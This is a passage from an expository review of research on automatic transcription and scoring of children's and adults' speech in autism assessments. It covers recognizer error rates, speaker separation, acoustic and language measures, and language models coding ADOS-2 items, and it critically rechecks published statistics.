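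In the 2026 results, transcripts had error rates of 39% to 42% for children with comparison scores of 6 or more, compared with about 33% for children with scores of 3 or less. Age made little difference within either group. A scoring program would therefore get the least accurate transcripts for the children who had shown the most autistic behaviour.

Age affects recognition accuracy more among younger children. *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* (Li, 2026) tested the Parakeet speech recognizer and found word error rates of 58.2% at ages three and four, 34.2% at five to seven and 14.7% at eight to eleven. The tasks also differed, with the oldest group mostly reading aloud and the younger groups saying single words and short phrases. Training a small add-on with children's speech cut the overall rate from 23.8% to about 12%, but the youngest group's rate was still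 about 37%.

In the 2025 study, Xu and colleagues also tried having a language model correct the transcript, using the recognizer's five best guesses for each utterance. This reduced the error rate on children's words from 55.2% to 52.6% for the recognizer that had not been trained on ADOS-2 sessions, but it did not help the one they had trained on those sessions. Adding the three previous utterances as context raised the trained recognizer's error rate on children's words to 55.6%, probably because those utterances already contained errors.

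Correction worked best on one-word utterances, where the language model replaced implausible words with more probable ones. This is risky for item A4, because if a speaker says "mideast" for "midwest" and the program writes "midwest", the transcript loses evidence for scoring that item.

Another approach is to keep only the utterances that a recognizer is likely to get right. In *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025), this reduced the word error rate to below 20% for utterances marked out by hand and below 30% for those marked out by a program. The remaining text gave fairly accurate counts of common words. It would be a poor basis for scoring A4 or conversation (A8), because the discarded utterances may be the unusual ones. According to the same study, recognizers are less suitable when researchers need the exact words a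 child used.

### Repetitions and hesitations

An utterance can have two correct transcripts. If someone says, "You're you're you're a bully," a verbatim transcript keeps the repetition, while a tidied one reads, "You're a bully." The tidied version is better for dictating an email, but an examiner coding echolalia (A3) or stereotyped language (A4) needs the verbatim one.

*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) compared 11 speech recognizers on the speech of people who stutter, scoring each against both verbatim and tidied transcripts. The recognizer with the lowest error rate against the verbatim transcripts, 17.2%, ranked fifth against the tidied ones. The recognizer that did best against the tidied transcripts had an error rate of 13.9% on those but 22.0% on the verbatim ones. Recognizers that use the preceding words to predict the next one tended to leave out repetitions,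 while those that rely more on the sound at each moment tended to keep them.

A low published error rate is little help in choosing a recognizer for autism research unless the study used verbatim transcripts. Even then, the overall rate can hide the errors that matter for this research. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), a recognizer transcribed repeated or broken-off phrases with 73% to 78% accuracy, but repeated or broken-off words with only 30% to 56%.

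Hesitations disappear even more often. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, found that a current recognizer, Qwen3-ASR, transcribed only 6.6% of the "uh"s and "um"s in recorded meetings. Its internal calculations usually ranked the missing "um" among the likeliest next words, but it output the word that followed instead. An add-on that used those internal signals raised the share to 74.0% without changing any other word. The same method did not recover repeated words. A program that counts hesitations could be improved this way, but one that looks for echoed phrases would still need a different recognizer or a human transcriber.

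### Working out who said what

If an examiner asks, "Do you like trains?" and the child answers, "Like trains," the child may be echoing. If the program swaps the speaker labels, the evidence of echoing disappears and the child appears to have asked about the examiner's interests. Without labels, the language model has to guess from the words who is speaking.

The usual measure of speaker separation is the diarization error rate:

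diarization error rate = (missed speech + noise marked as speech + speech given to the wrong person) / total speech

*Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Shrestha, Dympep and colleagues, 2026) tested two standard tools on home recordings of seven autistic children aged three to seven playing maths games with a robot. The better tool had an error rate of 30% and the other 51%, while two human annotators differed by 10%. Most of the better tool's errors came from confusing speakers. The team rejected another tool because it could not reliably tell the children from the robot.

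Training on similar recordings makes transcription much more accurate. On ADOS-2 recordings, a pipeline of standard tools that Xu and colleagues tested in 2026 had a diarization error rate of 73.4% and an average word error rate of 86.1%. Their own system, which learned to label speakers and recognize words together, had rates of 18.4% and 20.6%. The pipeline's word error rate was also far higher than Whisper's in the 2025 study, probably in part because that study gave Whisper one utterance at a time, so it did not have to find the speech first.

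Xu and colleagues also tested systems that did the two tasks in sequence. When speaker separation came first and cut an utterance in the wrong place, the recognizer received only a fragment. Giving one such system the correct boundaries lowered its word error rate from 28.6% to 22.1%. When recognition came first, word errors led to timing errors.

Overlapping talk remains a problem for both tasks. Xu and colleagues edited 505 pairs of utterances from the ADOS-2 recordings so that the speakers talked over each other. With one second of overlap, the combined rate of word and speaker errors rose from 27.8% to 46.2%, mostly because the system missed words. They had trained it without overlapping speech because the annotations for that speech were unreliable. Shrestha and colleagues also discarded overlaps and lost a substantial amount of audio. If a child often interrupts, the transcript would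 therefore omit many of the words spoken while interrupting, and an examiner would consider those words when coding conversation.

These errors affect some measures more than others. Across 84 children, words per minute from Xu and colleagues' automatic transcripts correlated at 0.97 with words per minute from human transcripts. The correlation for average utterance length in seconds was 0.70. A missing word and an added word can cancel out in a count, but both still change the wording that A4 depends on.

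Language models can sometimes infer the speaker from the conversation. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this on human-made transcripts in *Can Generic LLMs Help Analyze Child-Adult Interactions Involving Children with Autism*, using open models small enough to run on their own computers. They reported F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, with 1 being perfect. Given the five previous lines and their speakers, the best model scored 0.69 at telling whether a child or an adult had said a line in an ADOS-2 session. An older type of program that they trained for the task scored 0.81.

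The same study asked the models to interpret whole conversations. They scored 0.96 at identifying which of two ADOS-2 activities was under way, but only 0.58 at judging whether the child used complex sentences. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse. One model treated the question "Where does it go?" as a sign that a child was starting to use simple sentences, then classified the child as having only first words. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Humans made the transcripts, though, so speech recognition errors did not cause these mistakes.

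### The whole chain in the BOSCC study

In *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026) ran the process from recording to score in October 2026. They used the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change (BOSCC), a 12-minute session of play and conversation that researchers use to measure change during treatment. The BOSCC is separate from the ADOS-2, but two of its 20 items, on verbal exchanges about a topic and on stereotyped and echoed speech, resemble A8 and A4 respectively.

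The 163 recordings came from 38 children with an average age of 4.3 years. Seven were autistic, 16 had other developmental delays and 15 were typically developing. Human coders had scored the two six-minute halves of each recording separately, which gave 326 segments. They used a decision tree of yes-or-no questions to score each item from 0 to 5, where higher scores mean more atypical behaviour.

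Parakeet, the speech recognizer that Li tested by age, transcribed the recordings. A second program labelled each stretch of talk as the child's or the examiner's, and a third flagged speech that was hard to understand. The third program could make mistakes, and *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a best average F1 score of 0.66 for flagging such speech in recordings of minimally verbal autistic children.

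Language models then answered each question in the tree separately. The researchers counted a score as correct only if the model correctly answered every question on the human coder's path. A model that was right 80% of the time on each question would therefore get a five-question path right only 33% of the time, if its errors were independent.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each outcome so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

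| Item | Chance | Best without speaker labels | Best with speaker labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal exchanges on a topic | 14.3% | 28.9% | 33.6% |
| Stereotyped and echoed speech | 16.7% | 20.8% | 26.3% |

Prescott and colleagues tested seven model set-ups on the two items, and speaker labels improved the result in 12 of the 14 comparisons. The labels helped more with verbal exchanges, where the coder has to count the child's turns. One set-up's result rose from 15.9% to 33.6%.

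The two best results are above chance but far too low for a program to score children unaided. The 95% confidence interval for stereotyped speech runs from 18.9% to 34.0%, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because the calculation did not account for many segments coming from the same child. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so stronger models may do better.

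Audio did not consistently improve accuracy in the one model the researchers tested it with. Adding the recording to the labelled transcript raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points for verbal exchanges but lowered it by 7.9 points for stereotyped speech. With audio alone, the model did about as well as chance on both items. The researchers had split the audio into 30-second clips, which may have cut some exchanges in half. Giving the model four scored examples also had mixed results, raising accuracy to 37.9% for verbal exchanges but lowering it slightly for stereotyped speech.

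The model made some errors by misapplying the rules. In one exchange, the examiner asked which door to open, the child said, "number one," and the examiner asked where number one was. The model did not count the second question as part of the same exchange. It also wrongly marked unusual speech other than repetition as present in 21 of the 28 segments in which the human coder had found none.

Other errors began in the transcript. When a child said "A cookie!", the speech recognizer wrote "I'm cookie", and the language model treated the phrase as unusual self-reference. The phrase would have been unusual if the child had said it, so someone checking the model's reasoning against the transcript would probably have agreed with it, and would have found the mistake only by playing the recording.

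Prescott and colleagues did not report a word error rate for their recordings or repeat the test with human transcripts, so it is unclear how much better transcription would help. Only one person coded each segment, so there is also no measure of how often two trained coders would have agreed.

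## Scoring speech by counting words, pauses and pitch

The BOSCC study used language models to interpret conversation. In an older approach, software calculates features, which are numbers with fixed definitions, such as utterances per minute or average pitch. A classifier then combines them into a label or a score.

One common classifier, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

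probability of autism = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are one person's features. The software calculates the weights (the b's) that best fit data from people whose diagnoses the researchers already know. A support vector machine instead finds the boundary that best separates two groups, and a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees by majority vote. *Use of Automation Technologies and Data Mining in Speech Recognition for Autism* dates the spread of these methods in autism research to the 2000s and 2010s, when larger collections of recordings became available.

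### Seven measures of a six-minute conversation

Salem, MacFarlane and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating atypical language in autism using automated language measures*, applied this approach to ADOS-2 Module 3 sessions. Their 169 participants were aged 7 to 17. Of these, 96 were autistic, 45 had ADHD and 28 were typically developing.

The researchers analysed one activity, a conversation about friends, relationships and marriage. It lasted about six minutes and produced an average of 77 utterances per child, more than any other activity. Research assistants who did not know the children's diagnoses transcribed the recordings and marked every filler, false start and unintelligible stretch by hand, so only the counting was automatic.

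An utterance here is a main clause with any subordinate clauses, or a fragment that stands on its own, such as an answer to a question. Fillers include "um", "uh", "like" and "you know". A content maze is a false start that contains words other than fillers, as in "my mum, my dad taught us".

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Mean length of utterance | Average number of morphemes (meaningful units; "dogs" has two) in complete, fluent, intelligible utterances |
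| Number of different word roots | Distinct roots in the same utterances, so "play" and "played" count once |
| Um proportion | "um" / ("um" + "uh") |
| Content maze proportion | Content mazes / (content mazes + fillers) |
| Unintelligible proportion | Partly or wholly unintelligible utterances / all utterances |
| Utterances per minute | Attempted utterances / length of the activity |
| Repetition proportion | Words repeated from the examiner's previous turn, in runs of two or more / all the child's words |

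In an invented example, an examiner says, "So you play chess with Sam," and a girl replies with four utterances. Brackets mark her false starts.

- "Um, we play chess on Fridays."
- "(My mum) my dad taught us."
- "Uh, (Sam's got) Sam has a wooden board."
- "Um, he usually wins."

She says "um" twice and "uh" once, so her um proportion is 2/3, or 0.67. She makes two false starts and uses three fillers, so her content maze proportion is 2/5, or 0.40. The software counts three repeated words in "We play chess" because it treats "we" as a match for "you". She says 17 words, excluding fillers and false starts, so her repetition proportion is 3/17, or 0.18.

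That last figure is nearly five times the average for the autistic children in the study. But the girl took up the examiner's remark and added to it, which counts in a child's favour on the conversation item (A8), and the software can't distinguish this from echoing.

### What separated the groups

| Measure | Autistic | ADHD | Typically developing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of utterance | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
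| Different word roots | 151 | 186 | 163 |
| Um proportion | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Content maze proportion | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Unintelligible proportion | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Utterances per minute | 11.2 | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| Repetition proportion | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

The groups differed significantly on every measure except repetition. Content maze proportion separated them best, with diagnosis accounting for about 24% of its variation. The figure was 15% for utterances per minute and less than 10% for each of the others.

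Some of these numbers depend on more than the child's language. The count of word roots rises the more a child talks, and the children with ADHD produced about 90 utterances each, compared with just over 70 in the other groups. Utterances per minute falls if the examiner talks a lot, because it is calculated over the whole activity.

Content maze proportion also correlated at 0.46 with both the Social Affect score and the Restricted and Repetitive Behaviour score. Repetition proportion correlated at only 0.05 with the repetitive-behaviour score, although repeated speech is one of the behaviours it covers. Salem and colleagues suggest that children repeated the examiner too rarely in six minutes for the measure to work well.

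The researchers then used logistic regression to classify the 159 children with complete data, grouping those with ADHD and the typically developing children together as non-autistic.

| Information used | Autistic children flagged (of 89) | Non-autistic children cleared (of 70) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and IQ | 64 | 36 | 62.9% |
| Age, IQ and content maze proportion | 68 | 52 | 75.5% |
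| Age, IQ and all seven measures | 73 | 58 | 82.4% |

The paper appears to have swapped its labels for sensitivity and specificity, so the counts in the first two rows reverse them. Its published "specificity" of 71.91% for age and IQ matches 64 of 89, and 89 is the number of autistic children. With the labels corrected, the seven measures correctly identified nine more autistic children and 22 more non-autistic children than age and IQ did, so their main benefit was fewer false alarms.

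The 82.4% accuracy is probably too high. The researchers fitted the model and measured its accuracy on the same children. With 23 weights in the full model, not counting the constant, and only 159 children, some of the fit will be due to chance. The test was also partly circular, because the measures came from ADOS-2 sessions that the diagnostic team had reviewed. *Automated extraction of speech and turn-taking parameters in autism* avoided this circularity by using separately recorded conversations.

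Most earlier studies had compared autistic children only with typically developing ones, so adding an ADHD group was an improvement. The children with ADHD did not differ from the typically developing children on any measure, and Salem and colleagues took this as a sign that the measures capture something specific to autism. The evidence for that is thin, because they did not include children with language disorders, who might also make false starts and speak unclearly. They also excluded children with an IQ below 70 or current major depression, and they ruled out autism in everyone in the ADHD group, whereas many children in clinics have both autism and ADHD.

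The researchers called the work a proof of concept. Their long-term aim was to measure outcomes, and they did not intend the measures to be "immediately applicable to screening or diagnosis".

### Measuring pitch, rhythm and pauses

Transcripts leave out most of what examiners listen for when they code speech abnormalities (A2). Researchers try to measure these qualities from the recording using acoustic features. Hu and colleagues used such features to predict the A2 code in Module 4 sessions, which is closer to the examiner's task than predicting a diagnosis.

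Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (cycles per second). Listeners hear ratios between pitches, so researchers usually convert hertz to a logarithmic scale such as semitones:

difference in semitones = 12 × log₂(higher pitch / lower pitch)

A rise from 100 to 200 hertz and a rise from 200 to 400 hertz are both 12 semitones, or one octave. Converting hertz to semitones therefore lets researchers compare the pitch range of a deep-voiced teenager with that of a small child.

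Rhythm and pauses need separate measures because longer pauses can be mistaken for slower articulation. Fusaroli, Grossman and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a cumulative science of vocal markers of autism*, define speech rate as syllables per unit of time, including silences, and average syllable length as speaking time divided by the number of syllables. A pause is usually a silence of more than 200 milliseconds. Suppose a boy says 30 syllables in 15 seconds, five of them silent. His speech rate is 120 syllables per minute and his average syllable lasts a third of a second. If he pauses for five seconds longer, his speech rate drops to 90, but his average syllable length stays the same because he is still articulating at the same speed.

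Other features describe voice quality. Jitter is irregularity in pitch from one vibration to the next, and shimmer is the same for loudness. A steady note sung at 200 hertz also has energy at 400 hertz, 600 hertz and so on, and these frequencies are called harmonics. A breathy voice has more noise between them, so its harmonics-to-noise ratio is lower.

Loudness is hard to measure well because a child who leans towards the microphone sounds louder. Fusaroli and colleagues left it out for that reason.

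Studies of these features have often contradicted each other. Fusaroli and colleagues cite 17 studies from 2010 to 2016, of which 13 found a wider pitch range in autistic people and four found a narrower one. The median sample in that literature was 17 people. Their own study had 77 autistic children and adolescents, only seven of them girls, and 72 non-autistic children and adolescents. The participants made more than 1,000 recordings in Danish or American English. In both languages, autistic speakers had a moderately higher average pitch and moderately longer pauses. Differences in creakiness and other aspects of voice quality were small. The researchers concluded that no single acoustic profile was likely to fit all autistic people.

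### What voice added to words

The team that developed the seven language measures later combined them with acoustic ones. First, *Quantifying Voice Characteristics for Detecting Autism* (Asgari, Chen and Fombonne, 2021) used measures based on harmonics to distinguish 90 autistic young people from 28 typically developing ones. *Combining voice and language features improves automated autism detection* (MacFarlane, Salem and colleagues, 2022) then calculated ten voice measures and the seven language measures from one ADOS-2 activity for 158 children, 88 of them autistic, and used a support vector machine to classify the children.

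They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen autistic child gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-autistic child. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1.

| Measures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten voice measures | 0.780 |
| Seven language measures | 0.875 |
| All 17 | 0.921 |

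Voice was less informative than language, but it helped detect different children. The language model was better at detecting autistic children who were younger, had weaker language skills and talked for a shorter time. The autistic children detected by the voice model had better language skills. This is a good reason to use both models, since a fluent child who makes few false starts may still have unusual intonation. The difference also suggests that the language measures partly track language ability, which is separate from autism.

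Evidence that voice can separate autism from language disorder is scarcer. *Voice acoustics allow classifying autism spectrum disorder with high accuracy* uses a mixed comparison group that included children with developmental language disorder and typically developing children, and concludes that voice features can help with diagnosis. This comparison is more realistic than most, but a classifier also has to work on recordings made elsewhere.

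### New tasks, languages and rooms

In *Vocal markers of autism* (2022), Rybner and colleagues retrained a published method that had reached 88% accuracy. They used recordings of 132 boys, 74 of them autistic, who spoke Danish or American English. All the boys retold stories, and the Danish boys also described short videos. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Recordings used for testing | F1 score |
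|---|---|
| New boys, same task and language | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| Same boys, different task | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Boys speaking the other language, similar task | 0.40 and 0.45 |

The models' results varied widely even on boys from the same study who were not in the training data. When tested on a language they had not been trained on, the models did worse than chance, and in some tests they labelled every autistic boy as non-autistic. Danish and English are related languages, so moving from English to Mandarin might be harder still.

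A classifier may also rely on the sound of the room instead of the voice. Rybner and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of a widely used set of recordings, which found that successful algorithms relied more on background noise and echo than on the children's speech. Those algorithms would probably have failed if the autistic children had swapped rooms with the others.

Some speech features may carry over from one language to another better than others. *Autistic people demonstrate speech rhythm differences that are consistent across languages* (Ellwood, 2022) describes a study of English and Cantonese speakers in which differences in rhythm appeared in both languages, while other differences were specific to one.

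A more recent test had discouraging results. Kakouros and Myllylä (2026), in *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, calculated 88 acoustic features for each of 8,212 short stretches of speech from Finnish, French and Slovak children. They trained a classifier on one language and tested it on other children who spoke that language, then trained it on two languages and tested it on the third. The accuracies appear to be the share of stretches of speech classified correctly, not the share of children, so the third column shows how often a program that always answered "autistic" would be right.

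| Language | Autistic / non-autistic children | Speech from autistic children | Accuracy, same language | Accuracy, unseen language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 6 / 6 | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| French | 6 / 3 | 57% | 68% | 28% |
| Slovak | 37 / 29 | 56% | 63% | 56% |

The Finnish result, which looks the best, is no better than always answering "autistic", and neither is any result for an unseen language. The French result within one language is better, but it comes from only nine children. The Slovak figure of 63% is the most trustworthy because the sample was larger and every child did the same task with the same adult.

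Another weakness of the Finnish and French recordings is that the autistic boys were talking in therapy groups, while the others were talking in discussions the researchers had set up separately. Kakouros and Myllylä noticed that the two Finnish groups spoke in different styles, perhaps because the autistic boys knew their clinician better. A classifier could use that difference to tell the groups apart and appear to detect autism.

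*Cross-linguistic Prosodic Analysis of Autistic and Non-autistic Child Speech* (Myllylä and Kakouros, 2026), a companion analysis of the same recordings, found that autistic speakers had a lower average pitch, the opposite of the Danish and American result. Their voices were also clearer and less breathy across the three languages combined, but in the Slovak recordings the non-autistic children had the clearer voices. The loudness of autistic speakers varied more, though Fusaroli and colleagues avoided this kind of feature. Myllylä and Kakouros caution against describing a single "autistic voice". *Acoustic analysis of vowel production in adults with autism spectrum disorder*, based on a small sample in Cyprus, makes the same argument about vowels.

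### Estimating ADOS-2 scores from sound

Another option is to estimate how strongly a child showed autistic behaviour. *Reliably quantifying the severity of social symptoms in children with autism* (Eni, Zigel and colleagues, 2025) describes ASDSpeech, a system that uses 49 features, including pitch and duration, to estimate ADOS-2 scores from recordings of the sessions. The researchers trained it on 136 autistic children aged one to seven and tested it on 61 others, each assessed twice, a year or two apart.

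The Transmitter's *AI tool estimates social ability by analyzing speech* reports an accuracy of up to 60% at both assessments, which is hard to interpret for a score with many possible values. Accuracy did not differ significantly by age or sex. The system worked with recordings from a wall-mounted microphone in a busy medical centre, but people had to mark by hand which sounds came from the child.

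ASDSpeech estimated social scores much better than repetitive-behaviour scores. This is expected because hand flapping makes no sound and the ADOS-2 repetitive-behaviour score is unstable between sessions. All the children spoke Hebrew. They were also all autistic, so the study did not test whether the system would give low scores to non-autistic children.

### Adding a parent questionnaire

Newer systems often replace defined features with features a neural network learns from the recordings. *Multimodal AI for risk stratification in autism spectrum disorder* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used this method to screen toddlers. The study recruited 1,242 children aged 18 to 48 months through nine South Korean hospitals. Parents answered screening questionnaires in a mobile app and recorded themselves playing with their child.

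The first stage separated typically developing children from those who were autistic or at high risk. One network processed three minutes of free play, and another processed the text of the questionnaire answers.

| Information used in the first stage | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.769 |
| Questionnaire only | 0.942 |
| Both | 0.955 |

Adding sound to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.013, well within the margin of error. The second stage, which separated autistic children from those at high risk, used no sound. It combined another parent questionnaire with the results of simple tasks, such as whether the child responded to their name. The system relies mainly on questionnaires, and its results provide little support for scoring speech.

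Even the questionnaire figure is probably inflated. The researchers used the same screening questionnaires to help sort children into typically developing and high-risk groups, so the network was partly recovering the rule that had created the groups. Delayed language alone could also put a child in the high-risk group, so a network that detected only late talking would do fairly well in the first stage.

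In a small test set, the first stage flagged all 22 children who were autistic or at high risk, along with 23% of the typically developing ones. Bae and colleagues report about 80% agreement between the system's risk categories and bands of ADOS-2 scores, but they chose the boundaries that gave the highest agreement. Only 23 of the 37 children in the highest ADOS-2 band were also in the system's highest category. The researchers present the system as a way to help decide who needs a full assessment, not as a replacement for one.

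### Transparency and measuring change

The main advantage of defined features is that anyone can check them. If a program gives a girl a content maze proportion of 0.40, a speech therapist can find her two false starts in the transcript and count her fillers. Two clinics that apply the same rules to the same transcript will get the same number, whatever they know about her diagnosis or treatment.

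Learned features are harder to check. Bae and colleagues used a standard technique to estimate how much each phrase in the second-stage questionnaire affected the result. The technique indicated that "usually looks up and pays attention when spoken to" made a prediction of autism more likely, although the phrase describes a social strength. A clinician who saw this would have good reason to doubt the model or the technique.

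Counts can be hard to interpret even when they are easy to check. A content maze proportion, for example, rises if a child makes more false starts or uses fewer fillers. With 88 acoustic features, many of them technical descriptions of the sound spectrum, even a specialist would struggle to explain why one child scored higher than another.

These measures may be better suited to tracking change in one person than to diagnosis, because tracking does not require a number that separates autism from every other condition. The ADOS-2 tracks such change poorly. *Automatic speaker diarization for natural conversation analysis in autism clinical trials* points out that ratings by patients, parents and clinicians are open to placebo effects. A count of pauses would avoid these effects as long as expectations did not affect the child's own behaviour.

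But Salem and colleagues had not yet tested whether their measures stay steady when a child has not changed. This is a particular problem for short conversations. If a boy uses five fillers and one changes from "um" to "uh", his um proportion falls by 0.2, almost as much as the average difference between autistic and typically developing children. Six children in the study said neither word, so they had no um proportion.

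ASDSpeech was similarly accurate at two assessments, but this doesn't show that children whose social communication improved also got better scores.

More frequent recordings would help separate real change from ordinary variation. In *Identifying stable speech-language markers of autism in children* (2022), researchers collected weekly speech samples by telephone, partly to reach families far from a clinic, and found that some acoustic differences between groups remained stable over time. A trial would also need evidence that a change in the measure matters to the child. Few families would seek therapy to get a child to say "um" instead of "uh", but they might seek it to help the child tell a friend what happened at school and be understood.

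## Language models that score ADOS-2 items

A language model, unlike software that counts repeated words, can consider what both speakers meant and can work from the written scoring criteria without anyone first turning them into features. Researchers began publishing tests of such models on ADOS-2 transcripts in 2024. Most of those models are now outdated, but the studies also contain measurement errors that a better model would not remove.

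### From transcript and rubric to score

The researcher writes a prompt, which is the text the model receives. It usually contains the transcript, a definition of the item, a description of each code and an instruction to return a code with reasons. For conversation (A8), a model might return a 1 and explain that the child answered questions about his dog but seldom gave the examiner anything to follow up on. This set-up is called zero-shot if the prompt contains no scored examples and the model has not been trained on the task. The model produces the code like any other text, by choosing likely next words, so a second run may give a different code.

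In 2024, Jiang and colleagues built ADOS-Copilot, a system for Module 3, and tested how much the prompt matters. They gave one model, Qwen1.5-32B, five versions of the prompt and compared its codes with the clinician's using the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two codes. If the clinician gives two children a 0 and a 2 and the model gives both a 1, the error is 1. The figures in the "all eight items" column below are averages of the published errors for the single items, and they are higher than the averages printed in the paper.

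| Prompt contents besides the transcript | All eight items | Stereotyped language (A4) | Shared enjoyment (B4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item names and range of codes | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Full scoring criteria | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Criteria and a description of the activities | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Criteria and hospital statistics | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| All of these | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

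The full criteria reduced the error on both items shown, which is good evidence that the model used them to some extent. The hospital statistics gave the average code for each item and the proportion of autistic children. They nearly halved the error on shared enjoyment, but a model could do that by giving every child the usual code. With the longest prompt, the error on A4 was larger than the 0.89 from random codes.

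Jiang and colleagues asked the model for reasons along with the codes because they expected it to do worse if it returned only a code, and in their tests it did. The reasons were often too general to check, so the researchers added a second stage in which the model received the transcript again, with the code it had given, and picked out passages that supported that code. In one case it found seven passages to support a code of 1 for conversation.

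A clinician can check seven passages much faster than an hour of transcript. However, the second stage is a poor test of the code, because the model searches only for passages that support it. An hour of talk probably contains several passages that would fit a 0 and several that would fit a 2.

### Detecting unusual language in autistic adults

In December 2025, Hu and colleagues published a study of A4, the hardest item for models. They used the 44 Module 4 recordings described earlier, which came from 35 autistic people aged 16 to 37. Clinicians had coded 13 recordings as 0 on A4, 26 as 1 and five as 2. Hu and colleagues combined the 1s and 2s, so the models' task was to predict whether the A4 code was above 0.

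The researchers divided each recording into its 15 activities and kept the 11 that involved dialogue. After they removed poor recordings, 463 scenes remained. Google's software transcribed each scene and labelled the speakers. In the main prompt, the researchers included the dialogue and asked whether the patient showed any social language disorder, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. In another, they described the ten kinds of unusual language and asked which were present.

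Of the 463 scenes, 327 were labelled "A4 above 0". A program that answered "yes" every time would be right 70.6% of the time, with a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 70.6%. GPT-3.5, which had the best F1 score of the three larger models on the automatic transcripts, was right 69.1% of the time.

Hu and colleagues did not report specificity, but it follows from the figures they did report:

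- GPT-3.5's sensitivity was 93.22%, so it correctly flagged about 305 of the 327 positive scenes.
- Its positive predictive value was 71.52%, so it flagged about 305 / 0.7152 = 426 scenes in all.
- The other 121 flagged scenes were false alarms, which leaves 15 of the 136 negative scenes correctly cleared, or 11%.

These counts give an accuracy of 320/463, or 69.1%, which matches the published figure. The same calculation gives the specificities below.

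| Program | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Specificity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 70.6% | 100% | 70.6% | 0% |
| *Automatic speaker labels* | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 70.3% | 100% | 70.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 70.3% | 100% | 70.3% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.1% | 93.2% | 71.5% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 90.5% | 70.8% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% | 78.0% | 72.3% | 28% |
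| *Human speaker labels* | | | | |
| GPT | 82.0% | 82.5% | 91.1% | 80% |
| Gemini | 69.1% | 89.6% | 72.8% | 20% |
| Mistral | 56.6% | 57.7% | 75.1% | 54% |
| Qwen | 49.2% | 43.9% | 73.5% | 62% |

Mistral and Qwen2 evidently answered "yes" to every scene, yet had the highest accuracy and F1 score of any program on the automatic transcripts. The difference between the two GPT results is clearer in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is about 0.05 for GPT-3.5 with automatic labels and about 0.59 for GPT with human labels.

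Hu and colleagues credit the improvement to accurate speaker labels. The labels probably helped, but Gemini was given them too and still correctly scored only a fifth of the negative scenes as negative. In the paper's example, the human-labelled transcript also differs in wording from Google's, so better transcription may also have helped GPT.

### One label for a whole session

The scene counts suggest that each scene inherited its session's A4 label. At 11 scenes per recording, the 31 recordings with a code above 0 would provide 341 positive scenes and the other 13 would provide 143 negative ones. The study had 327 positive and 136 negative scenes, which is what would remain after removing 21 poorly recorded scenes.

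Most of the positive recordings had a code of 1, which can mean an occasional odd phrase in an hour of otherwise flexible speech, so some scenes labelled positive probably contain no odd phrases. On those scenes, the scoring would penalize a model that correctly found nothing and reward one that answered "yes" to everything. For the later Think-Plan-Ask study, Hu and colleagues had annotators check individual scenes, which is a better basis for this kind of test.

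Scene results are also a poor guide to how a program would classify a person. Under one rule in the paper, a person counts as having a language disorder if the model answers "yes" to at least one scene. Suppose a model correctly answers "no" to 80% of negative scenes, as GPT did with human labels, and its errors are independent. The chance that it answers "no" to all 11 scenes from someone with an A4 code of 0 is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%, so it would wrongly flag about 91% of such people. Errors on the same person's scenes are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true share wrongly flagged would probably be lower, but the rule still makes false alarms much more common for people than for single scenes.

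### Comparisons with older programs

The abstract reports that language models improved on older programs by more than 10% in both sensitivity and positive predictive value. The older programs, such as BERT, are smaller language models that the researchers trained on labelled scenes. Their sensitivity equals their accuracy in every row, which happens when software averages the results for "yes" and "no" scenes, weighted by how common each is. GPT's sensitivity covers only the "yes" scenes, so the two sets of sensitivity figures measure different things.

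GPT-3.5 and the older programs also seem to have been tested on different samples. The accuracy of each of the five older programs corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 97, such as 67 out of 97 for a program called ALBERT. This suggests that they were tested on about a fifth of the scenes, although the researchers describe pooling results from all the scenes. ALBERT's other figures match those of a program that always answers "yes". The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think that GPT-3.5 was better than the older programs at this task.

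The comparison of speaker-separation tools has the same problem. Hu and colleagues write that Google's tool improved every measure, but they list a higher accuracy for Microsoft's tool (72.7%) than for Google's (69.1%). Microsoft's figure equals 32/44, so it may refer to whole recordings instead of scenes.

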